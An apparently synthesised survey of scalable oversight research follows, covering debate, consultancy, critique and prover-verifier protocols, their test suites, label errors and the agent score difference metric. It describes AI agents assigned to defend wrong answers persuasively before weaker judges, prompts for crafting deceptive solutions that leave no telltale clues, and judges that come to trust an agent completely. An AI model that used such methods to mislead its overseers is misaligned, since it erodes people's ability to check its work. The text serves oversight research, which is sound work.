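# Shared benchmarks and open libraries for comparing scalable oversight protocols

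## Oversight protocols and why their results were hard to compare

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check. Today's training methods mostly assume that people can check the work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters cannot do this, the same training produces answers that merely sound true.

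A scalable oversight protocol is a procedure meant to solve that problem. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, gets help from one or more stronger AI systems and then gives a verdict or a reward. The stronger system is called the agent, and the judge has no reason to trust it. The capability gap is whatever the agent has that the judge lacks (a text, reasoning ability, a tool). In debate, the best-known protocol, two copies of a system argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018.

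### Imitating a judge who cannot check

Such a procedure is hard to test. If the judge has no way of knowing the right answer, the experimenter probably doesn't either, so nobody can grade the experiment. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing questions with known answers and making the judge artificially weak.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a research design, building on sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts must then get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. Experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

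In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU contains exam questions in specialised subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer. Participants could chat freely with a language model. On MMLU they scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model's best score without them was 66%. On QuALITY the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%.

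The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task after the researchers dropped one unusually strong performer from each group. A later reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also weakens the case that the MMLU gain came from oversight. It found that participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to answer correctly. That pattern is consistent with a simple policy of answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest. This policy raises the team's score without anyone catching a model error, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

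Later experiments kept the answer key but weakened the judge in different ways. Most often, the agent reads a text that the judge never sees. Some researchers instead use a smaller model as the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), only the agent has a calculator.

### The protocols on one maths problem

In a school math problem, for example, Mia buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 6 pencils to each of 3 friends, and the question is how many she has left. The right answer is 30. A plausible wrong answer is 42, which comes from subtracting 6 once instead of three times. The judge sees the problem with both answers and has to say how likely each one is to be right.

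In the judge-alone baseline, the judge reads the problem without help and assigns, say, probability 0.6 to the answer 30. Any useful protocol should beat this baseline, which also appears in the literature as "naive judge", "blind judge" or "QA without article".

In consultancy, a single agent argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In the random form a coin toss picks the side, so half the time the agent must defend 42 as persuasively as it can, perhaps by insisting that the three friends shared six pencils between them. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who is dishonest half the time and no one around to contradict it. In the open form the agent chooses its own side. On a problem this easy a strong model would choose 30, so the risk sits in the harder problems where it chooses wrongly and the judge goes along. (Recchia and colleagues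 trace the term "open consultancy" to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who meant an agent trained to win the judge's approval. In their own experiments, as in some others, nobody had trained the agent to do that.)

Debate adds an opponent, so one agent argues for 30 and another, usually a copy of it, argues for 42. In simultaneous debate, both agents write their arguments for a round without seeing the other's. In sequential debate, one agent speaks and the other can respond immediately. Both versions rest on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Here, the agent arguing for 42 has to answer the point that three friends took six pencils each.

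In a critique protocol, the judge sees an answer and a model's explanation of what is wrong with it. If the answer is 42 and the critique is that the solution should have subtracted 18, the judge only has to check that step. In more ambitious versions, people also supervise the critic, using the same kind of feedback that trains the model it criticizes.

Prover-verifier games come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science. A powerful prover claims that the answer is 30. A limited verifier, called the judge in other protocols, asks for the steps, checks them, and accepts or rejects the claim. The game should be complete, meaning that a true claim from an honest prover usually passes, and sound, meaning that a false claim seldom passes, whatever the prover does.

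Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate soundness with a conference schedule that must meet ten requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a requirement picked at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/10, however the prover answers. A faulty schedule would pass twenty independent checks at most about 12% of the time. Experiments with language-model judges have no comparable bound, because nobody knows how often a given model will accept a given bad argument. Machine learning researchers have mostly used prover-verifier games as a training method, to make a strong model's solutions easier for a weak reader to check.

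### Scoring a verdict

The simplest score is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. It ignores confidence, so a judge who gives an answer a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one who gives it 0.99.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the truth. If the judge puts 0.8 on the correct answer, 30, the score is ln 0.8, about −0.22. Scores range from minus infinity, for certainty in the wrong answer, to 0, for certainty in the right one. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. For the same judge it is −[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²] = −0.08, and the worst possible value is −2. Both rules are "proper", meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the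 Brier score because one confident mistake can send an average of log scores to minus infinity.

The choice of metric can change whether a protocol appears to help. Michael and colleagues scored judges on a leaderboard by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops gets −1. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time, far above chance, but averaged −1.24, so they would have scored better by not listening to the consultant.

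### Five test beds before 2025

Between 2023 and 2024 several groups tried these protocols out, each with its own apparatus.

Michael and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions, and the judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotes, not the story. People played every role in the main experiment, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to stop, and the baseline was random consultancy. In a side experiment, GPT-4 served as debater and consultant.

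Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic also used QuALITY and withheld the story from the judge. His debaters were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 that he trained by reinforcement learning, and he trained a judge model alongside them on the correct answers. Each debater made one opening statement and never saw the other's. The baseline was a judge that saw no arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again withheld the story from the judge. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had a large language model (LLM) write sixteen arguments and a second model pick the most convincing one. Both language models and people served as judges. The baselines were random consultancy and the judge answering alone.

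*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, nine in all, including mathematics and code, and used only language models as judges. It compared debate with random consultancy, open consultancy and the judge answering alone. On tasks with a source text, it also compared debate with a judge that had read the text.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) returned to QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates against copies of itself before a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. They used three forms of consultancy, differing in strength. In the single form, one consultant argues for a randomly assigned side. The ensembled form averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one per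 side. The double form shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant has seen the other's.

Four of these five test beds therefore share a dataset and a capability gap, and their accuracy figures look as though they belong in one table:

| Study | Agent | Judge | Debate | Random consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
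| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 77.7% | – | 67.0% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | 77% | 68% (single) | – |

In the debate column, three quite different set-ups with a language model as judge score within two points of one another, but this agreement means almost nothing because two of the judges had very different baselines. Without the story or any other help, Khan and colleagues' judge got 48%, which is about chance with two options, while the judge in Radhakrishnan's Anthropic study got 67%. Debate therefore added 28 points in the first study and about 11 in the second. Khan and colleagues used the hard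 subset of QuALITY and Radhakrishnan used a random sample of the whole dataset, but the judges were also different models, so we can't tell how much of the 19-point gap between baselines comes from the questions.

Consultancy is no better as a common reference, because the procedure varies between papers. The judge questions the consultant in Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' experiments, but not in Arnesen and colleagues'. Length limits differ too. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, Michael and colleagues let the judge end the session at will, and Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much of the story a debater could quote. Debate's lead over random consultancy in judge accuracy is 22 points with Khan and colleagues' language-model judges, 10 with their human judges and 9 in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments. Arnesen and colleagues also tested double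 consultancy, which reached 75% accuracy, only 2 points behind debate.

Much of the spread probably comes from the judge. A judge who always believes the lone speaker scores 50% under random consultancy, since the speaker is wrong half the time. The same credulity lowers accuracy much less in a debate, where the two speakers contradict each other. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before fine-tuning, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, and they trained the judge to be more sceptical because they wanted a tougher baseline. Khan and colleagues' 54% came from language-model judges without that correction. A large lead for debate may therefore be due as much to a gullible judge as to debate itself.

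Results on withheld stories also do not carry over to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat the judge alone for all but their weakest judge when the agent had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks without such a text, the advantage was small or absent. Even their QuALITY results are not comparable with those of Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues, because they paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, while the other two studies used the wrong answer that readers had marked as most tempting.

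Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded from this record that the field had many protocols but no systematic way to compare them, and that experiments built around debate did not extend to other protocols. They also objected to the baselines. A judge working alone without the text is bound to do badly. Random consultancy is weak because in half of cases the judge hears only the wrong side, as Kenton and colleagues had already conceded. Open consultancy has the opposite problem, since its results depend on how often current models choose the right answer. Sudhir and colleagues proposed scoring the agent instead of the judge, using the agent score difference, which measures how much more the agent earns for arguing for the truth.

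Making the results in the table above comparable would have taken more than a new score. A common framework also needs the same tasks, including the same wrong answers, and shared code for the protocols, so that "consultancy" always means the same procedure. It needs the same judge, with the same prompt and training, and the same limits on words, rounds and samples. The judge is the hardest of these to standardise. In Anthropic's debate agenda, the judge is trained together with the debaters as part of the protocol, so a framework that fixed the judge in advance would be testing a different protocol.

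## The task suite: known answers, plausible wrong answers and a gap between agent and judge

Most machine learning questions with published answers are useless for testing oversight, and the pencil problem shows why. Somebody must know that the answer is 30 more reliably than any model in the experiment does, since every score depends on that label. There must also be a wrong answer that an agent can defend. A hurried reader could arrive at 42, but nobody would believe that Mia has −5 pencils left, so an agent assigned −5 loses under any protocol. The judge has to be unsure of the answer, or the protocol can't improve the judge's accuracy. The agent also has to know something the judge doesn't, because otherwise both sides in a debate are only guessing.

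These requirements conflict. Questions that leave a judge unsure often have unreliable answer keys, because the people who wrote the keys found the questions hard too. Well-checked datasets tend to be old and easy, and current models may have seen the answers in training.

### Nine tasks from existing datasets

Kenton and colleagues built the broadest suite of the early experiments. They drew 128 questions for each of nine tasks from public datasets and usually reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. They wanted to go beyond tasks that withhold a story from the judge, because they expect superhuman systems to outdo people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents.

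In three "extractive" tasks the agent has a text that the judge can't see. In five "closed" tasks both see the same question, and the gap comes from using a weaker model as the judge (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro 1.0) than as the agent (Gemini Pro 1.5). The ninth task adds images.

| Task | Questions | What the judge lacks | Where the wrong answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story | Another option in the dataset |
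| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles | The article | The opposite answer |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the answer | Another option |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Knowledge | Another option |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common falsehoods | Knowledge | Another option |
| GPQA | As above, without the explanation | Knowledge and reasoning | Another option |
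| GSM8KQA | School maths, answered by Python programs | Reasoning | A program that runs to a different result |
| PrOntoQA | Synthetic logic puzzles | Reasoning | The correct proof with "is" and "is not" swapped |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing | Another option |

On MMMU the judge has no disadvantage relative to the agent because Gemini Pro 1.5 played both roles. It was the only one of the four judges that could read images. The task therefore tests whether copies of a model can help it, which is a different problem from overseeing a stronger system.

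In several of the other tasks, the gap between agent and judge is smaller or odder than it looks. Models probably know many BoolQ answers without the article, and Kenton and colleagues recommend the task mainly as a quick first check. In GPQA-extractive, the agent arguing for the wrong answer has to take its evidence from a text that explains why the other answer is right, which favours the correct answer for reasons that have little to do with the protocol. On QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues cite earlier results from Khan and colleagues, whose judges did better with verified quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and did no better with more rounds. QuALITY may therefore largely measure the value of a tool that checks quotes, which human overseers of much stronger systems are unlikely to have.

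Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 errors were logical mistakes by the judge, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. On TruthfulQA, 6 of the 12 came from ambiguous questions, where the debater defending the wrong answer chose an interpretation that supported it. It's hard to call those six errors failures of oversight, since a careful person might have given the same verdict.

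The number of questions is another limit. A judge who gets 80% of 128 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. Comparing two protocols on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a lead of a few points on one task is still weak evidence that one protocol is better.

The suite has even fewer useful questions for protocols in which the agent picks its own side, because those protocols are only really tested when the agent picks wrongly. In open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. The judge therefore has a mistaken consultant to catch on about 46 of the 384 questions in the three extractive tasks.

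### Writing wrong answers to order

If agents rarely make mistakes on their own, the experimenter has to supply them. GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, doesn't include wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs for each problem, then paired one that produced the right answer with one that didn't. These are real model mistakes, but nothing ensures that they are plausible.

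Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 GSM8K problems to demonstrate SOlib, their library for comparing protocols, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the wrong answers on purpose. They had found that when the same model could choose a side on a sample of these problems, it argued for the right answer over 90% of the time. They used a single prompt to have the model brainstorm errors that an AI might make on the problem, draft at least three complete wrong solutions, evaluate each for plausibility, and report the best one after editing.

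The prompt encourages the model to make conceptual errors, because the agents would have calculators and nobody would believe a solution that added two numbers wrongly. Better errors include subtracting two numbers in the wrong order, or reading "4 more than last time" as if last time's number were 4 higher. The prompt also advises using every number in the problem. That makes 42 a poor wrong answer for Mia's pencils, because the calculation behind it ignores how many friends she has.

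Much of the prompt deals with clues that have nothing to do with maths. The wrong solution should match the format of the right one and contain no remark that gives the mistake away. It should include the faulty step, since a judge might notice a gap, and it should not reach an impossible result, such as a negative height. A judge who can spot the wrong answer by its style will do well under every protocol, so the comparison won't show which protocol works better. Showing a model both solutions without the problem would be an easy way to test for such clues.

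The method has two weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both writes the wrong answers and decides which are plausible, so the tasks reflect a single model's judgment. It is also one of the agents that later defend those answers.

The capability gap between the agents and the judge was supposed to come partly from the agents' calculators. But a calculator mostly exposes arithmetic slips, and the prompt had ruled those out. The remaining gap came mostly from the difference between the agent models and the judge, GPT-4o mini, which was already fairly good at these problems. Its average Brier score without help was −0.24, against −0.5 for a judge with no idea. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative, and they suggest harder datasets and richer tools, such as code execution and formal verification.

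### Marking the error as well as the answer

With a correct label, the experimenter can check whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not why. Suppose the judge rejects 42 because it thinks that 4 boxes of 12 make 46 pencils. The verdict still counts as a success in judge accuracy, even though the reasoning is wrong. This matters if the protocol will be used to train models, because an agent that wins by getting judges to reject wrong answers for bad reasons has learned to persuade, and the same skill may work against right answers on harder questions.

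*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues for datasets with labels that identify the actual error, mainly because such labels can help explain why debate might work less well on harder questions, which accuracy alone can't do. The judge may find the debates harder to follow, or the debaters may be relying more on specious arguments. The second explanation is much worse for debate as a training method.

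FindTheFlaws has five families of data, with 2,432 samples that its annotators marked as reliable. Each sample has a long worked solution that experts have either validated or marked with its errors:

- Adversarial MedQA contains model-written solutions to medical exam questions, and all of its errors are genuine model mistakes.
- GPQA Diamond Plus pairs correct step-by-step solutions to hard science questions with flawed ones that experts wrote.
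- Modified TheoremQA contains correct and flawed solutions, both model-written, to problems that involve applying theorems.
- Python650 contains arguments for and against the correctness of short programs.
- CELS covers US law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with an expert's mark on every sentence.

A model must first judge whether a solution is correct or flawed. Recchia and colleagues score this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model accepts flawed solutions and when it rejects sound ones. For flawed solutions, the model must also identify the error, and a Claude Sonnet model decides whether its description matches the expert's. Each pair of figures in the table gives the best model's score, then the baseline.

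| Dataset | Reliable samples | Is it flawed? (F1) | Which error? (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 222 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80.4% / 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 382 | 0.80 / – | 69.1% / 78.5% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 190 | 0.87 / – | 87.4% / 90.5% |
| Python650, judging programs | 1,266 in the family | 0.98 / 0.98 | – |
| Python650, judging arguments about programs | | 0.97 / 0.89 | 76.8% / 59.6% |
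| Python650, right verdict from a bad argument | | – | 40.1% / 26.4% |
| CELS Law | 40 (522 sentences) | 0.90 / 0.91 | 81.9% / 58.7% |
| CELS Lojban | 120 (1,218 sentences) | 0.90 / 0.92 | 86.6% / 86.7% |
| CELS Surgery | 212 (2,282 sentences) | 0.94 / 0.94 | 81.9% / 84.6% |

The baselines differ by dataset. For MedQA, the baseline is a single clinician, who did much worse than the best model, and for surgery it is a majority vote of three clinicians. No human took part for GPQA and TheoremQA. Instead, Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solution, asked it to find the first error, and checked whether it agreed with the solution's author. On GPQA, o3 and the author disagreed more than a fifth of the time, even though o3 could see the correct solution. Some of the disagreement comes from o3's mistakes, but some probably comes from real vagueness about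 where an argument first goes wrong, which sets an approximate upper limit on any score for that dataset.

Models that are equally good at spotting flawed solutions can differ in how well they explain the flaw. On GPQA, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. Measuring only a judge's accuracy would miss this weakness.

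The closest match to the pencil example is the part of Python650 where an argument gives the correct verdict on a program but does not identify its actual errors. The best model found the problem 40.1% of the time, and the human baseline was 26.4%. Error labels are meant for items like these, but experts agree so little that the labels themselves are doubtful. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be inherently ambiguous. They also warn that their Claude grader may favour certain ways of describing an error, and that errors planted for an experiment may differ from those a deceptive model would choose.

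Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model on several tasks, and others scored between it and the expert baseline or best model, so an experimenter can use the published scores to pick a weak judge, a stronger agent and a trusted reference. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents would start from a higher level.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach to maths on a larger scale, with 3,400 step-by-step solutions from twelve open models. Experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. Three annotators had to agree, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more when the first three didn't. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably also leaves cases that are clearer than average.

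In their data, 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K contained a faulty step. The rate was 18.8% on the harder MATH dataset, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking the final answer is therefore a good substitute for checking the reasoning on grade-school problems, but not on olympiad problems. The models that wrote these solutions are now old, so current rates may be lower.

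Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran pilot debates on maths for their preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their protocol, a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In one pilot the critic endorsed a wrong total after checking the proposer's arithmetic but not its reading of the problem. In another the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the key claim without proof. The answer key would mark the second debate as a success, so they left maths out of the main experiments.

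### Wrong labels

Elasky and colleagues wanted hard problems that a program can grade, but found that most available benchmarks either had unreliable labels or were saturated, meaning that models already got nearly everything right. They abandoned BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because the labels were too often wrong. Another shared framework, the Neural Interactive Proofs codebase, does use APPS, a set of programming problems. They dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the original ARC-AGI because of saturation. That left CodeContests+, a set of competitive-programming problems with improved tests, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The team later added three maths datasets, after correcting the labels in one of them.

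Even a respectable dataset can have many flawed tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks, each with a written specification and tests that decide whether a solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues audited all of them, mostly with language models, and flagged problems in 646 (57%). The most common problem was an ambiguous specification, followed by broken tests and tests so weak that trivial code passes.

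The specification for task 120 requires a series of dates that includes both the start date and the end date. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test requires nine. In task 258, the specification requires the programmer to use a constant that the tests never define, so every solution that follows the specification crashes.

The 57% figure is rough. The auditors checked their pipeline against a stronger model on only five transcripts, although the pipeline independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported. They also accepted a new test only if the dataset's reference solution passed it. This protects good solutions but would leave an error in the reference solution uncorrected.

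Elasky and colleagues argue that bad labels hurt debate more than other protocols. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, the judge endorsed 90% of the answers that the tests marked wrong when it had seen a debate, but only 30% when it saw just the answer. They explain this by saying that a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that the code will fail a test, even when the test is mistaken. That doesn't quite fit the numbers, since such a critic would push the judge towards rejecting the code. Their worked examples suggest a simpler explanation. In task 120, both debaters wrote code that met the specification and the judge correctly endorsed it, but the verdict was recorded as an error because the test was faulty. Their main experiments use other datasets, so it is still unclear how much the repairs would reduce the 90%.

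Problems of this kind go well beyond code. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab examined nine widely used benchmarks and sorted the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading errors, such as a grader that rejects "$4.00" because the key has "4". They flagged questions whose results didn't fit the rest of the test, such as those that strong models fail and weak models pass, and had experts review them. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. Correcting the faults can change rankings a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on the corrected version of GSM8K.

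Estimates of the error rate in GSM8K vary. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford post, estimates about 5%, while the post's count of 88 invalid questions out of 997 is closer to 9%. A separate check of the first 100 questions found about 30 invalid, but nearly all of those were grading errors, and only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong key. Grading errors mostly disappear when the judge chooses between two fixed options, but ambiguous questions and wrong keys remain, so SOlib's 100 questions probably include between two and nine bad ones.

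### What a 5% error rate does to a comparison

Imagine a suite of 1,000 two-option questions where the key is wrong on 50. A judge who is always right scores 95%, so that is the cap, while a judge who guesses still scores 50%. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad questions, a true accuracy of *a* shows up as

0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.9*a* + 0.05.

If judges are right 90% of the time under protocol A and 86% under protocol B, their measured scores are 86.0% and 82.4%, so the true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.6. The agent score difference also shrinks by a tenth under the same assumption, because on a mislabelled question the agent arguing for the truth counts as the liar.

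Errors in the answer key matter more when the two protocols behave differently on the 50 bad questions. Suppose that under protocol B the judge relies mostly on what it remembers from training, including the published wrong answers. It gets 817 of the 950 good questions right (86%) and agrees with the key on all 50 bad ones, for a total of 867. Under protocol A the judge gets 855 good questions right (90%) and, because it is usually right, agrees with the wrong key on only 5 bad ones, for a total of 860. Protocol B therefore scores higher, 86.7% to 86.0%, even though its judge is less accurate.

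Fifty wrong labels can move the measured gap by up to 5 points in either direction. Debate's 2-point lead over double consultancy in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments would fall within that range if their questions had a similar error rate.

Label errors do the most damage when the agent writes its own answers and is very accurate. Suppose an agent truly solves 98% of 1,000 problems, again with 50 wrong keys. The key marks 69 of its answers wrong, including 19 real mistakes on correctly labeled problems and all 50 answers to mislabeled ones, 49 of which are correct. A perfect judge would endorse those 49 and so appear to be fooled by 71% of the answers marked wrong.

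### Saturation and the size of the gap

Saturation harms some protocols more than others. When the experimenter assigns the sides, a dataset that the agent has mastered is close to ideal as long as the judge still needs help with it. The dataset becomes useless once the judge has mastered it too.

When a protocol lets the agent choose its own answer, an agent that solves nearly every problem is enough to ruin the test, because the judge has hardly any wrong answers to catch. Elasky and colleagues' strongest proposer on code solved 73.7% of 976 problems, which left about 257 wrong answers for the judge to reject. At 97% there would be about 29, and many of those would be label errors.

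Whether a dataset is saturated depends on the models, so the capability gap is a property of the dataset, agent and judge together. Elasky and colleagues measured it by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. The gaps on code were much smaller, between 8 and 14 points. Solve rates are easy to publish and show whether a pairing tests oversight at all, but they don't predict how much a protocol will help. The Qwen pair with the narrowest gap was one of the three pairs for which debate helped.

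### Fixed suite or replaceable tasks

The argument for a fixed common suite is that disagreements between studies never get resolved without one. Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully reconcile Khan and colleagues' results on debate with Kenton and colleagues' weaker ones, because the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. A shared suite would remove one of those differences, but sharing a dataset isn't enough to make results comparable. Kenton and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues both used GSM8K, but their results aren't comparable because the first group asked judges to choose between two programs and the second between two written solutions, one of them designed to mislead.

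But a fixed suite keeps its label errors and loses its capability gap as models improve. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues took the opposite approach with SOlib, which accepts any labelled set of questions that each have a right and a wrong answer. Experimenters can switch to harder questions without changing the protocols, but if they each choose their own, their results again become hard to compare.

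Publishing the suite in numbered releases is probably sensible. Each release would freeze the questions, wrong answers and labels, along with solve rates for some common models, and the next would drop faulty or saturated tasks. Elasky and colleagues plan to publish their repaired BigCodeBench in roughly this form, with a version history for each task so that anyone can restore the original. However, researchers would have to rerun older protocols on every release, and Kenton and colleagues' sweep alone took about five million model calls.

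Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to find faults in BigCodeBench, on the reasonable assumption that when two careful debaters disagree, the question may be bad. Faults that only matter under other protocols are less likely to show up this way, so a suite repaired mainly through debates could end up favouring debate.

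## The agent score difference: rewarding honesty over dishonesty as a single number

When every question has a right answer and a plausible wrong one, judge accuracy is the obvious way to score a protocol, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that, if the aim is alignment, the score should reflect what an agent would learn from training on the judge's verdicts. An agent that is rewarded as much for lying as for telling the truth has no reason to be honest, however accurate the judge is.

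### The protocol that believes everything

Their main example is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses an answer and the judge gives that answer a probability of 1. If a strong model picks 30 for Mia's pencils, the judge accepts it and judge accuracy goes up. If the model mistakenly picks 42, the judge accepts that too. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet choosing its own side on GSM8K problems, OpenTrust would score above 90% even though it involves no oversight. A weak judge in a real debate might struggle to match that score.

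Something like OpenTrust could also emerge from training. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed training an agent to pick a side and argue for it as convincingly as possible. Roger warned that a judge trained alongside the agent may learn that the agent is nearly always right and trust it completely. The agent would then earn the maximum reward every time, so further training couldn't change it. To prevent this, he proposed that the judge score each argument as if a coin toss had picked the side.

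When a real coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, a judge who believes everything scores 50%, so random consultancy doesn't have the OpenTrust problem. It is still a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that debate's lead over random consultancy is worth knowing, but that lead doesn't help anyone find the best protocol. The judge-alone baseline is also too easy to beat, and there is no obvious way to adjust for how much information or intelligence each protocol gives the judge.

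### Two runs and two probabilities

Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what the agent earns for honesty with what it earns for dishonesty. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and p(true) is the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and p(false) is the probability that the judge then gives to the false answer. The agent's score in each run is the logarithm of the judge's probability for the answer it defended, so

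ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer, 30, and the judge gives it a probability of 0.8. In a fresh conversation, the same consultant argues for 42, and the judge gives that a probability of 0.6. The judge favours the consultant's answer both times, but slightly more when the consultant is honest, so the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0.

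When the judge answers alone, the two runs are identical because no agent speaks. If the judge gives the right answer, 30, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer, 42, a probability of 0.4, the ASD is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is the judge's log-odds on the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this judge-alone baseline to supervised learning, because an agent trained this way earns its reward by agreeing with what the judge already believes. They therefore think the baseline becomes usable even when the judge lacks a text that the agent has.

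Simultaneous debate between identical debaters is another special case. In both runs, one copy argues for 30 and the other for 42, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as "the agent". Then p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the ASD is again the judge's log-odds on the truth, which is a way of scoring the judge.

| Case | p(true) | p(false) | ASD, log version | ASD, Brier version |
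|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultant in the example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Judge alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Simultaneous debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.2 |

In a sequential debate the transcripts do differ, because one debater speaks last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found a significant bias in favour of the second debater. If the agent speaks second in both runs and gains 0.1 each time, p(true) might rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and p(false) from 0.3 to 0.4. The difference stays at 0.4, but the log ASD falls from 0.85 to 0.69.

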